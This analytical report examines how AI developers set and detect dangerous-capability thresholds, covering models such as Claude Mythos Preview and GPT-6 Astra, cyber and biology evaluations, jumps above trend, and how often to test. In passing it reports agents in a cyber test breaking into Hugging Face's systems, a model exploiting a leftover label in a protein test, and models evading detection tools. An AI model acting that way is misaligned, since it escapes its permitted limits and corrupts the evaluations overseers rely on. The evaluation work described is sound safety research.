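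Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stricter measures against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as it had for every earlier model. Its policy at the time required it to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold, although it had not determined that Opus 4 had done so. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier, Anthropic had warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

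Later assessments are also evidence against a leap. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview considered a nearly identical threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4, yet Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed it. The stricter safeguards of May 2025 therefore show when Anthropic could no longer rule out a crossing, rather than when the capability arrived.

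All three crossings in the table that came with a clear warning were declared as a precaution, while o1 and Astra had measured crossings without a clear warning. The rules explain part of this pattern. A developer that sees a threshold approaching tends to reclassify as soon as the evidence becomes ambiguous, so a gradual approach usually ends in a precautionary crossing. A measured crossing is more likely when a model moves through the ambiguous range quickly. With so few cases, the table can't show how common fast growth is.

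### A crossing announced in advance: OpenAI and biology

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the card weeks after releasing the tool, so even this warning reached users late.

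In June 2025 OpenAI gave a second warning and described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and treated it as High despite not having definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The new classification came about five months after the first warning, and OpenAI used part of that time to prepare safeguards.

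The warning came in time, but nobody has confirmed that models crossed the threshold as it predicted. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 was inconclusive. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still treated the company's newest model as High in biology as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

The Astra results show why the question is hard to settle. OpenAI compares the model with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge, and Astra passed the indicative threshold on three. Two of those three may be saturated. On one of them, a set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The 63% may understate what the model knows and the 90% is an upper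 bound, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. OpenAI also attributed very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often, rather than to changes in ability.

The evidence is clearer for the next level up, Critical. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. One of OpenAI's tests asks a model to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored about 0.53, below the indicative threshold of 0.60. Astra was also below the threshold on the three other current tests. OpenAI described these thresholds as preliminary. It set those for the three newest tests partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, so the distance to those thresholds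 depends partly on the experts' judgment.

### Alerts without crossings: Gemini

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow a more direct check on early warning. In cyber, the alert came before any model crossed the critical level, as intended. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025 and that the company responded by adding safeguards and testing more often. Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, also reached the alert threshold but stayed below the critical level.

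In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was also at the cyber alert threshold but below the critical level, even though it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on a test where Deep Think had solved four. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer version of the test, so that version could still detect further progress. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms and documents, lists the later Gemini 3.1 Pro as also between those two levels.

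For CBRN, by contrast, the alert and a possible crossing of the critical level came in the same assessment. Google DeepMind ran full evaluations on Deep Think because it differed so much from earlier 2.5 Pro models. Deep Think became the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, and the company could not determine whether it had also reached the critical level. The buffer between the two is meant to ensure that the alert comes first. The company took precautions, including measures to block dangerous answers and monitor use.

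Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, so the earlier warning was a false alarm. Google had strengthened safeguards for Deep Think, as Anthropic had for Opus 4, because it could not rule out a crossing. Google later resolved the uncertainty, but Anthropic still had not done so for a stronger model almost a year later.

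### Cyber: from High to restricted release

OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It first treated a model this way in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on 23 January that the company would "reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon", according to HackerNoob.tips (2026), so the public had only weeks of warning. OpenAI again described the classification as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

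GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 received the same classification over the following months. By July, all three models in the GPT-5.6 family had exceeded the High threshold on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a program to recover a hidden piece of text. Test results now supported a classification that had begun as a precaution, but the category stayed the same, so it did not show when this change happened.

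Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assessed the model for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and reported the cyber results separately. In the cyber tests, Mythos Preview was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners for defensive work, and said the policy did not require this.

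Without a threshold, there was also no alert level for Opus 4.6 to reach. The first signs came during the training of Mythos Preview itself, when early results suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic then held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide use by staff, the first time it had held such a review. Staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the public learned of the results six weeks later. During those six weeks, the latest published assessment covered a less capable model than the one Anthropic already had internally.

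### A crossing with little notice: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) explains why the company kept Sol below Critical. OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget to attack widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol researched for days, found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program. But it never produced a complete working exploit, which OpenAI called "evidence against classifying it as Critical". When OpenAI previewed the model, it also warned that benchmark thresholds could not cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

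The next finding came 29 days later. Astra performed so strongly in a few days of cyber tests that, on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that measurements now showed Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later.

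On the published evidence, this crossing was missed, because the assessment of Sol raised no alert and the next model was above the threshold. Sol's High rating gave no warning either. OpenAI had given every main model since GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating, so it didn't indicate how close Sol was to the top of the High range.

Some partial results did suggest that Sol was getting closer to the threshold. It gained control through a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. On a cyber range called Doing Life, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for GPT-5.5. An alert based on partial progress might have gone off in July. But the outside testing company Irregular had found Sol only level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, so a forecaster could also reasonably have expected a smaller next step.

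Before release, OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it launched the model about four weeks after the first announcement. It delayed parts of Astra's development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. But a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and Astra was already in use inside the company.

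Some of the necessary protection was in place because of an earlier accident, and a developer can't rely on that happening before the next threshold. Agents running a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and tightened its controls. Shortly after introducing those controls, it found that Astra might be Critical.

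The decision to call the crossing measured is based on both benchmarks, on which Astra far outscored Sol, and supervised attacks. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, its targets' source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours, though that version lacked some of the usual protections, and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In an operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

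This is direct evidence, but the classification required judgment. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert tests in the system card covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A stricter reading of the definition could have kept the model in the "cannot rule out" category for longer.

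### AI research: the same answer with less confidence

Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models have not crossed its threshold for AI research capability, but on weaker and weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests that the company had used to show that a model was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. For Mythos Preview, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, but with "less confidence than for any prior model".

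Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra gain to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It acknowledged that its remaining evidence was poor. Performance trends are noisy and describe the past, and staff reports about a model's strengths are subjective. Testers who use the speed of progress to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold will also find out late, because they can't observe two years of progress in one year until much of it has happened.

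METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which is close to the rate in the threshold. To cross the threshold, AI must also be responsible for the acceleration, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution was uncertain. A developer could be near this threshold for months without any single test result showing when it crossed.

OpenAI has rated its models below High in AI self-improvement, its name for the same field. Astra solved 32 of 41 real research bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, still below the indicative threshold. In this field, neither company has yet reported that a model measurably crossed a threshold or taken a precaution like the one Opus 4 prompted in biology.

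### Who sets the thresholds and publishes the results?

Developers set the thresholds in the table and can change them between models. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical levels in September 2025, between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. The CBRN level had referred to a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, and the new version referred to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although it scored higher on several biology tests. The company said the new framework was better calibrated to real harm, which may be true, but the alerts for the two models don't measure the same thing.

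Revising a threshold can also put models over it without any change in what they can do. In 2026 Anthropic replaced one of its thresholds for autonomous AI with a new one about opportunities for sabotage, and it believes several of its past models would meet the new definition. Anthropic also plans to reword its threshold for new biological weapons, because on a very literal reading many existing models already give "significant help" to the people it describes.

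Developers decide which version of a model to test and whether a later one needs a full assessment. Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited checks on the final one, after judging that the two did not differ materially in capability. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview for its expert tests in biology. Both choices save time, but they leave developers relying on quicker tests to detect any late gain in capability.

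The tests can be faulty in ways that outsiders would not discover. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some versions of its model had used a label left in the software to determine how many correct answers to look for. Late in its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put the company at risk of underestimating the model. Both companies disclosed these problems voluntarily, so other errors could remain unknown.

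A warning can also be published too late for the public to use it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and still hadn't published one when Fortune reported the omission on 9 April. This was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold. People outside the company could use the model before they could read the safety results that should have been their warning that it was getting closer to a dangerous level.

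## Were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra jumps or points on a fast trend?

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra reached new levels of cyber ability with little public warning. Their risk classifications don't show how unusual those gains were. Whether the gains were jumps or the next points on a fast trend depends on how each model's scores compare with what earlier progress predicted.

### Measuring a jump in months

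Plot the scores of the best earlier models against time, on a scale where progress has been roughly a straight line. Suppose the line rises by b points a month and predicts a score of P on the day a new model appears. If the model scores S, it is

(S − P) / b

months ahead of trend. On an index that has been rising by 2 points a month, a model that scores 160 when the line predicts 150 is five months ahead. For time horizons, one counts doublings instead. A model with a four-hour horizon where the trend predicted two hours is one doubling ahead, which is four months if horizons double every four months.

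Dividing by b exaggerates the lead if earlier progress was very slow. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, puts this ten months ahead of trend, but mainly because scores had hardly moved for nearly a year. The score is also doubtful. OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that had not memorised answers might not be able to score above about 84%.

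*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, measured jumps in the history of technology the same way. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure. One was the first nuclear weapon, measured by explosive energy for a given weight. Across the trends studied, such events happened about once per thousand years of records. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain sudden changes.

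AI Impacts required a jump of at least ten years of progress for even its smaller category of discontinuity. If a time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A model seven months ahead of trend would not count, even though seven months can be longer than the gap between two safety tests. The historical base rate is therefore a reason to doubt claims of jumps that large, but it is little help in estimating how often AI models arrive several months ahead of trend.

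One model above the line is also not enough to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace. If later models stay the same number of months ahead, progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. If their lead keeps growing, progress has sped up.

### A cyber trend that kept getting faster

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

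How surprising a model looks depends on which of these trends a tester has in mind. If horizons really double every 4.7 months but the tester expects eight, then t months after the two curves separate, a model exactly on the faster curve will seem to be

t × (8/4.7 − 1) ≈ 0.7t

months ahead. After six months it would look about four months early, although nothing unusual had happened. A tester who keeps seeing jumps of this kind probably has an outdated baseline.

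Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above the faster trend too, so an outdated baseline can't explain their whole lead. The faster trend did not depend on any one model, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each earlier model in turn.

The size of the lead is much harder to establish, because both models scored almost perfectly on AISI's six longest tasks, even with the token limit, and AISI has few human timings for those tasks. The test therefore shows that both models had long time horizons but gives little basis for estimating an upper limit. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

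Anthropic and OpenAI exceeded the trend within about a month of each other, which is some evidence of a faster pace across the industry, since a discovery inside Anthropic would not explain OpenAI's result. But both could have made a similar one-time gain, for instance by training larger models.

### Seven months ahead, or less than one?

Other analysts' estimates of Mythos Preview's lead differ widely. Brackets give 90% intervals where the source reports them.

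| Estimate | Trend used for comparison | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cyber index | Leading models since early 2025 | 7 months (3 to 13) | 3 months (1 to 5) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, pooled cyber tests | Leading models on each test | 0.75 months | 1.4 months |
| Anthropic, general capability index | Anthropic's own models | About 5 months | None |
| *How good is Mythos?*, general capability | Leading models from all developers | 1 to 2 months | None |

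The two cyber estimates partly describe different versions of the model. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than an earlier internal one. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate is for the April version, while the sceptical analysis relied on AISI's results for the earlier one. Epoch AI also found the earlier version to be very close to GPT-5.5. A tester who checked only that version would have missed much of the gain. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always need a new model release.

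The choice of tests explains more of the difference. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and Mythos Preview gained much of its lead on a few hard ones, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, neither of which the sceptical analysis used. That analysis drew its strongest evidence from CyberGym, where models must crash programs using known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is nearly saturated. Leading models can cause some crash more than 95% of the time, but the instructions don't make clear that they must use the specified flaw.

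*How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6, in its best attempt, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The first complete attack therefore needed a much smaller gain than the change from no completions to three might suggest.

Of the two estimates, Epoch AI's is more relevant to the April version, and even the low end of its interval is three months. However, it mostly measures how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, and the case for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker.

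Part of that case rests on a sharp rise in reported flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also offered those partners up to $100 million in credits, so they could afford to search far more code than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

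The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source program, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Other users reported fewer false alarms, which saves human time. Testers would have to compare models at equal spending to tell whether better results come from better models or bigger budgets. However, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

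### Anthropic's bend and the return to trend

Anthropic checked whether the pace of improvement in general capability had changed, using its own version of Epoch AI's index. This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen break and another to those after it. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was used as the break.

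Much of that range comes from where the break in the trend is placed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it, which is roughly five months of progress. If all the extra progress came in the two months after Opus 4.6, the pace over those months was about 3.5 times normal. If it was spread over the four and a half months after Opus 4.5, the pace was about 2.1 times normal. A break at Opus 4.6 also leaves only one new model to define the later trend line.

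The size of the lead is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic acknowledged that a different reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional. Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview only with its own models, so part of the bend could come from the company catching up with or overtaking competitors. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's score on Epoch AI's public index and found a lead of about one month over all developers' models, or two months with a different choice of benchmarks.

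The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on which dates are used. The sceptical analysis dated other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Dating it by general release would shorten its lead by a month for every month the release came after the announcement. But Anthropic's staff had an early version six weeks before the announcement, so the lead was larger if measured by when the model existed.

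Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the earlier trend line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend and within the margin of error. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, infers that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and attributed those gains to human research, without giving details. Under either explanation, the gain could be a one-time event.

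Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, though, so it shows only that Anthropic's smaller models kept to the old pace. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is a better test of what happened to the strongest ones. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic described the new model's cyber scores as only modestly higher. If Mythos Preview had started a much faster trend at Anthropic, two months should have brought a larger gain. The evidence fits a one-time jump better, though it comes from only one later model.

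### Astra and the range that was meant to last

Astra's most striking result came three months after its release, on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weaknesses.

A model starts on a networked machine with no login details. It has to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

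| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Eleven successes out of eleven imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76%. The change from Sol was therefore large, but nobody can express it in months ahead of trend, because AISI tested only these three models, all released between July and November 2026, and there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Success counts also don't show how close Sol came to succeeding. The success rate alone would not show the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the median time fell by almost two-thirds.

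AISI had designed the cyber range to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

A mistake in the router's settings made the range easier than AISI intended, because it let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running, but no security team watched the network or responded to attacks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, along with some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

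Most of these conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. They do much less to explain the gap between the models, because AISI also tested Sol with its safeguards disabled and no defenders. The router mistake may be an exception, since one discovery could account for much of the difference if the Astra models found the shortcut and Sol didn't.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the range's design, responded on the day AISI published. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably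 break into any hardened organisation. It based the term "step change" on a judgment about what defenders now face, not on a fitted trend.

### The same gain on a graded scale

The testing company Irregular ran Sol and Astra on tests with a wider range of difficulty. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives a model an objective and real software and devices with no planted flaws. The results below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

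| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

On this scale, Sol already succeeded at some challenges and Astra still failed at most of them. Astra solved about two and a half times as many as Sol, a big gain but one that looks much less abrupt than the change on Zero Energy. The difficulty bands don't reliably rank the challenges, since Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones, but the Elite band does mark a limit that neither model passed. One of Astra's successes, an attack through a browser's JavaScript engine, depended on Irregular having turned off the browser's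 sandbox.

The rise from 15% to 38% is about 1.2 in log-odds. On the flatter curve from the interval calculations (s = 2), an increase of that size requires a fourfold rise in effective compute, which takes more than seven months at the pace of Anthropic's normal year. But OpenAI's verdicts on the two models came less than two months apart. Either effective compute grew much faster than in a normal year, or hacking skill rises more steeply with effective compute than that curve assumes. Outsiders can't tell which unless OpenAI publishes effective compute for both models.

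The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, was small. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found. Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Progress from spring to September looks less sudden when averaged over both steps, and some of Astra's gain may have made up for the small gain from Sol.

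Astra's gain was also uneven. Irregular's evasion tests, which measure how well a model avoids security and monitoring tools, showed no real improvement across three models. GPT-5.5 scored 54%. Sol scored 56% in July but 51% when Irregular compared it with Astra, so differences of a few points mean little. Zero Energy could not show this weakness because it had no defenders. A model that can break into a network but has become no better at hiding is more dangerous where defenders are slow or absent.

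### Which kinds of "sudden" apply?

The evidence is strongest that Mythos Preview was above trend in developing exploits. Epoch AI's interval excludes zero, and AISI's separate tests also put the model above the earlier trend line. The evidence is weak for finding flaws, where spending rose at the same time. In general capability, the model's lead is about five months against Anthropic's own models but may be only a month or two against the whole industry. Its cyber results also exceeded what AISI's February trend would have predicted.

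The evidence on Astra most strongly supports a steep rise from one model to the next, which appears on both Zero Energy and Irregular's graded tests. The gain was also unexpected. AISI had thought its range would last longer, and OpenAI had judged Sol to be below the Critical level only a month before it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. Astra was probably also above trend, but the tests that separate it most clearly from Sol were too new to have a trend.

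Neither model provides evidence of a mathematical discontinuity. The early version of Mythos Preview was weaker than the April one, so the model passed through at least one intermediate level. Astra improved on challenges that Sol could already sometimes solve. A developer would have to test many closely spaced versions from training to find a discontinuity, but outsiders have results for only one or two versions of each model.

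Later models can also make a jump look like part of a trend. Mythos Preview and Astra arrived about five months apart. If gains of that size keep coming at that rate, a trend line fitted in 2027 will be steeper, and neither model will be far above it. Testers can check this only if they run the same hard test on each new generation. Irregular's published results show how easily changing the test can make results hard to compare. Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber rose from about 10% (19 of 197 challenges) in the July report to 15% (34 of 226) in the later one, but the two reports used different versions of the benchmark.

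## What happens to testing intervals if growth is uneven?

Claude Mythos Preview seems to have brought several months of progress in exploit development at once. If models sometimes advance this abruptly, a buffer sized for steady growth may be too small. A simple calculation shows how often the buffer would fail and how much it would help to test more often.

### Steady growth plus random jumps

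Measure capability in doublings, and suppose that it rises at a steady rate g but occasionally also jumps. Let Δ be the interval between tests, b the buffer in doublings, and J the total size of any jumps during the interval. In the worst case, the last test fell just short of the alert level. The model then passes the threshold before the next test if

g × Δ + J > b.

Without J, this is the earlier condition for steady growth. The developer can use that condition to determine whether a schedule will work, but once J is included, they can only estimate how likely the schedule is to fail.

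These numbers are illustrative. Steady growth doubles the capability every eight months, and the buffer is 1.5 doublings. Jumps occur at random, once every 18 months on average. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one doubling, so small jumps are more common than large ones.

In six months, steady growth uses up 0.75 doublings, which is half the buffer, so six-month testing misses a crossing only if jumps add more than the remaining 0.75. There is a 24% chance of exactly one jump in six months, and one jump is large enough 47% of the time. There is a 4% chance of two or more jumps, which together are large enough 84% of the time. The total chance of a missed crossing is about 15%.

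If the developer tests every three months, steady growth uses only a quarter of the buffer, and a jump has less time to occur. The chance of a missed crossing in one interval falls to about 5%.

A tester who looked only at the average trend could easily overlook this risk. Capability in the example doubles about every five and a half months on average, with the jumps included. Someone who fitted a smooth curve would expect 1.1 doublings in six months and conclude that a buffer of 1.5 was enough.

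Faster steady growth leaves less of the buffer for jumps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 131 days since 2023. If steady growth alone matched these trends, the worst-case chance for a six-month interval would rise from 15% to 18% using the trend since 2019, or to 26% using the trend since 2023. These figures are somewhat too high, because METR's trends already include any jumps that occurred.

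### Finding out sooner or being warned

Comparing 15% with 5% exaggerates the benefit of testing every three months, because there are twice as many intervals in which to miss a crossing. A fairer measure follows a capability from far below the alert level until it passes the threshold, and asks how often no test raises an alert first. If G is the growth in one interval, the share of crossings missed is

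average of max(G − b, 0) ÷ average of G.

The top line counts only growth beyond the buffer, because the last test before a missed crossing must have found the capability more than b below the threshold.

| Tests | Buffer | Share of crossings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 1.5 doublings | 16% |
| Every three months | 1.5 doublings | 11% |
| Continuous | 1.5 doublings | 7% |
| Every six months | 2.5 doublings | 7% |

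Even a developer who tested continuously would miss some crossings, because about 22% of the jumps are larger than 1.5 doublings. Such a jump can carry a model from below the alert level to above the threshold with no time for a test in between. In this example, adding one doubling to the buffer prevents as many missed crossings as replacing six-monthly tests with continuous ones.

More frequent tests shorten the time before the developer discovers that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the crossing is equally likely at any point between tests, the average delay is three months with six-monthly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. Two weeks may be soon enough for a capability that is dangerous only after release, but not for one that needed better security during training.

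Testing more often also gives more warning of steady growth. Without jumps, the buffer of 1.5 doublings lasts 12 months. A developer who tests every six months gets between 6 and 12 months' notice, and one who tests every three months gets between 9 and 12. But a developer can get notice of a jump larger than the current buffer only by using a larger buffer or forecasting the jump.

These percentages count an alert as a success even if it comes the day before the crossing. If the developer needs three months to put safeguards in place, the worst-case chance of not having enough time is about 29% with tests every six months. With tests every three months it is 15%, the same as the chance of getting no warning at all when testing every six months.

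Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's old rules left little or no room for jumps. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the company's security. It aimed for a sixfold buffer with its fourfold testing interval, so in the worst case steady growth could use up all but a factor of 1.5 of the buffer. Google DeepMind's 2024 buffer was exactly one testing interval long, which left no room for a jump. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's later framework a score of 10% for testing frequency, because the framework mentions a "safety buffer" but does not explain what it is or what determines how often the company tests.

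### How large can a jump be?

An exponential distribution makes very large jumps extremely rare, and nobody knows whether they are that rare in AI capabilities. Suppose instead that the share of jumps larger than x doublings is 1/(1 + x)². This heavier-tailed distribution has the same mean of one doubling, but more very small jumps and more very large ones.

| Buffer | Jumps larger than the buffer, exponential | Jumps larger than the buffer, heavy-tailed |
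|---|---|---|
| 1.5 doublings | 22% | 16% |
| 3 doublings | 5% | 6% |
| 5 doublings | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 9 doublings | 0.01% | 1% |

The small buffer stops a larger share of jumps in the heavy-tailed case than in the exponential case, because most heavy-tailed jumps are tiny. But a developer who wants to stop 99% of jumps needs a buffer of about 4.6 doublings in the exponential case and nine in the heavy-tailed case. Nine doublings separate a time horizon of two minutes from one of 17 hours, so an alert level set that far below a 17-hour threshold would have gone off years ago.

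Jumps that exceed the 1.5-doubling buffer also go further past it if jump sizes are heavy-tailed, by 2.5 doublings on average, compared with one doubling if sizes are exponential. In the heavy-tailed case, the developer would typically discover a model far above the threshold, and safeguards designed for the threshold might not be enough for it.

We can't tell from past jumps which distribution is right, because there have been too few of them. At one jump every 18 months, six years of records would contain about four. Four jumps in six years are statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from one every seven months to one every five and a half years. The sizes are even harder to estimate. After 20 jumps, which would take 30 years, the chance of having seen none above five doublings would still be 87% in the exponential case and 57% in the heavy-tailed case. A record with no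 jumps that large would therefore be weak evidence that they don't happen.

The size of an individual jump is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview's lead at seven months, or about 1.5 doublings if cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months. The estimate's interval runs from 0.6 to 2.8 doublings, so it isn't clear whether that jump would have fitted inside the example's buffer.

### When the tests have gaps

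The discussion so far assumes that every test measures capability correctly and that the only problem is timing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies tests that may fail to detect a danger that is already there.

They assume that all dangers can be placed on one scale of severity, and that tests can be ordered by the severity they detect. Tests at each level have a detection rate, which describes how good they are at revealing that a system has reached it. The tester's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate is a constant k, and a system's true level y is above the threshold y\*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

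exp(−k × (y − y\*)).

The further a system is above the threshold, the more tests have a chance to catch it. In one set of illustrations, Bova and colleagues use a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The stronger set of tests has four times the detection rate of the weaker one. They then let both rates fall to a low level for danger levels above 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

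| | Stronger tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage: average lag | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
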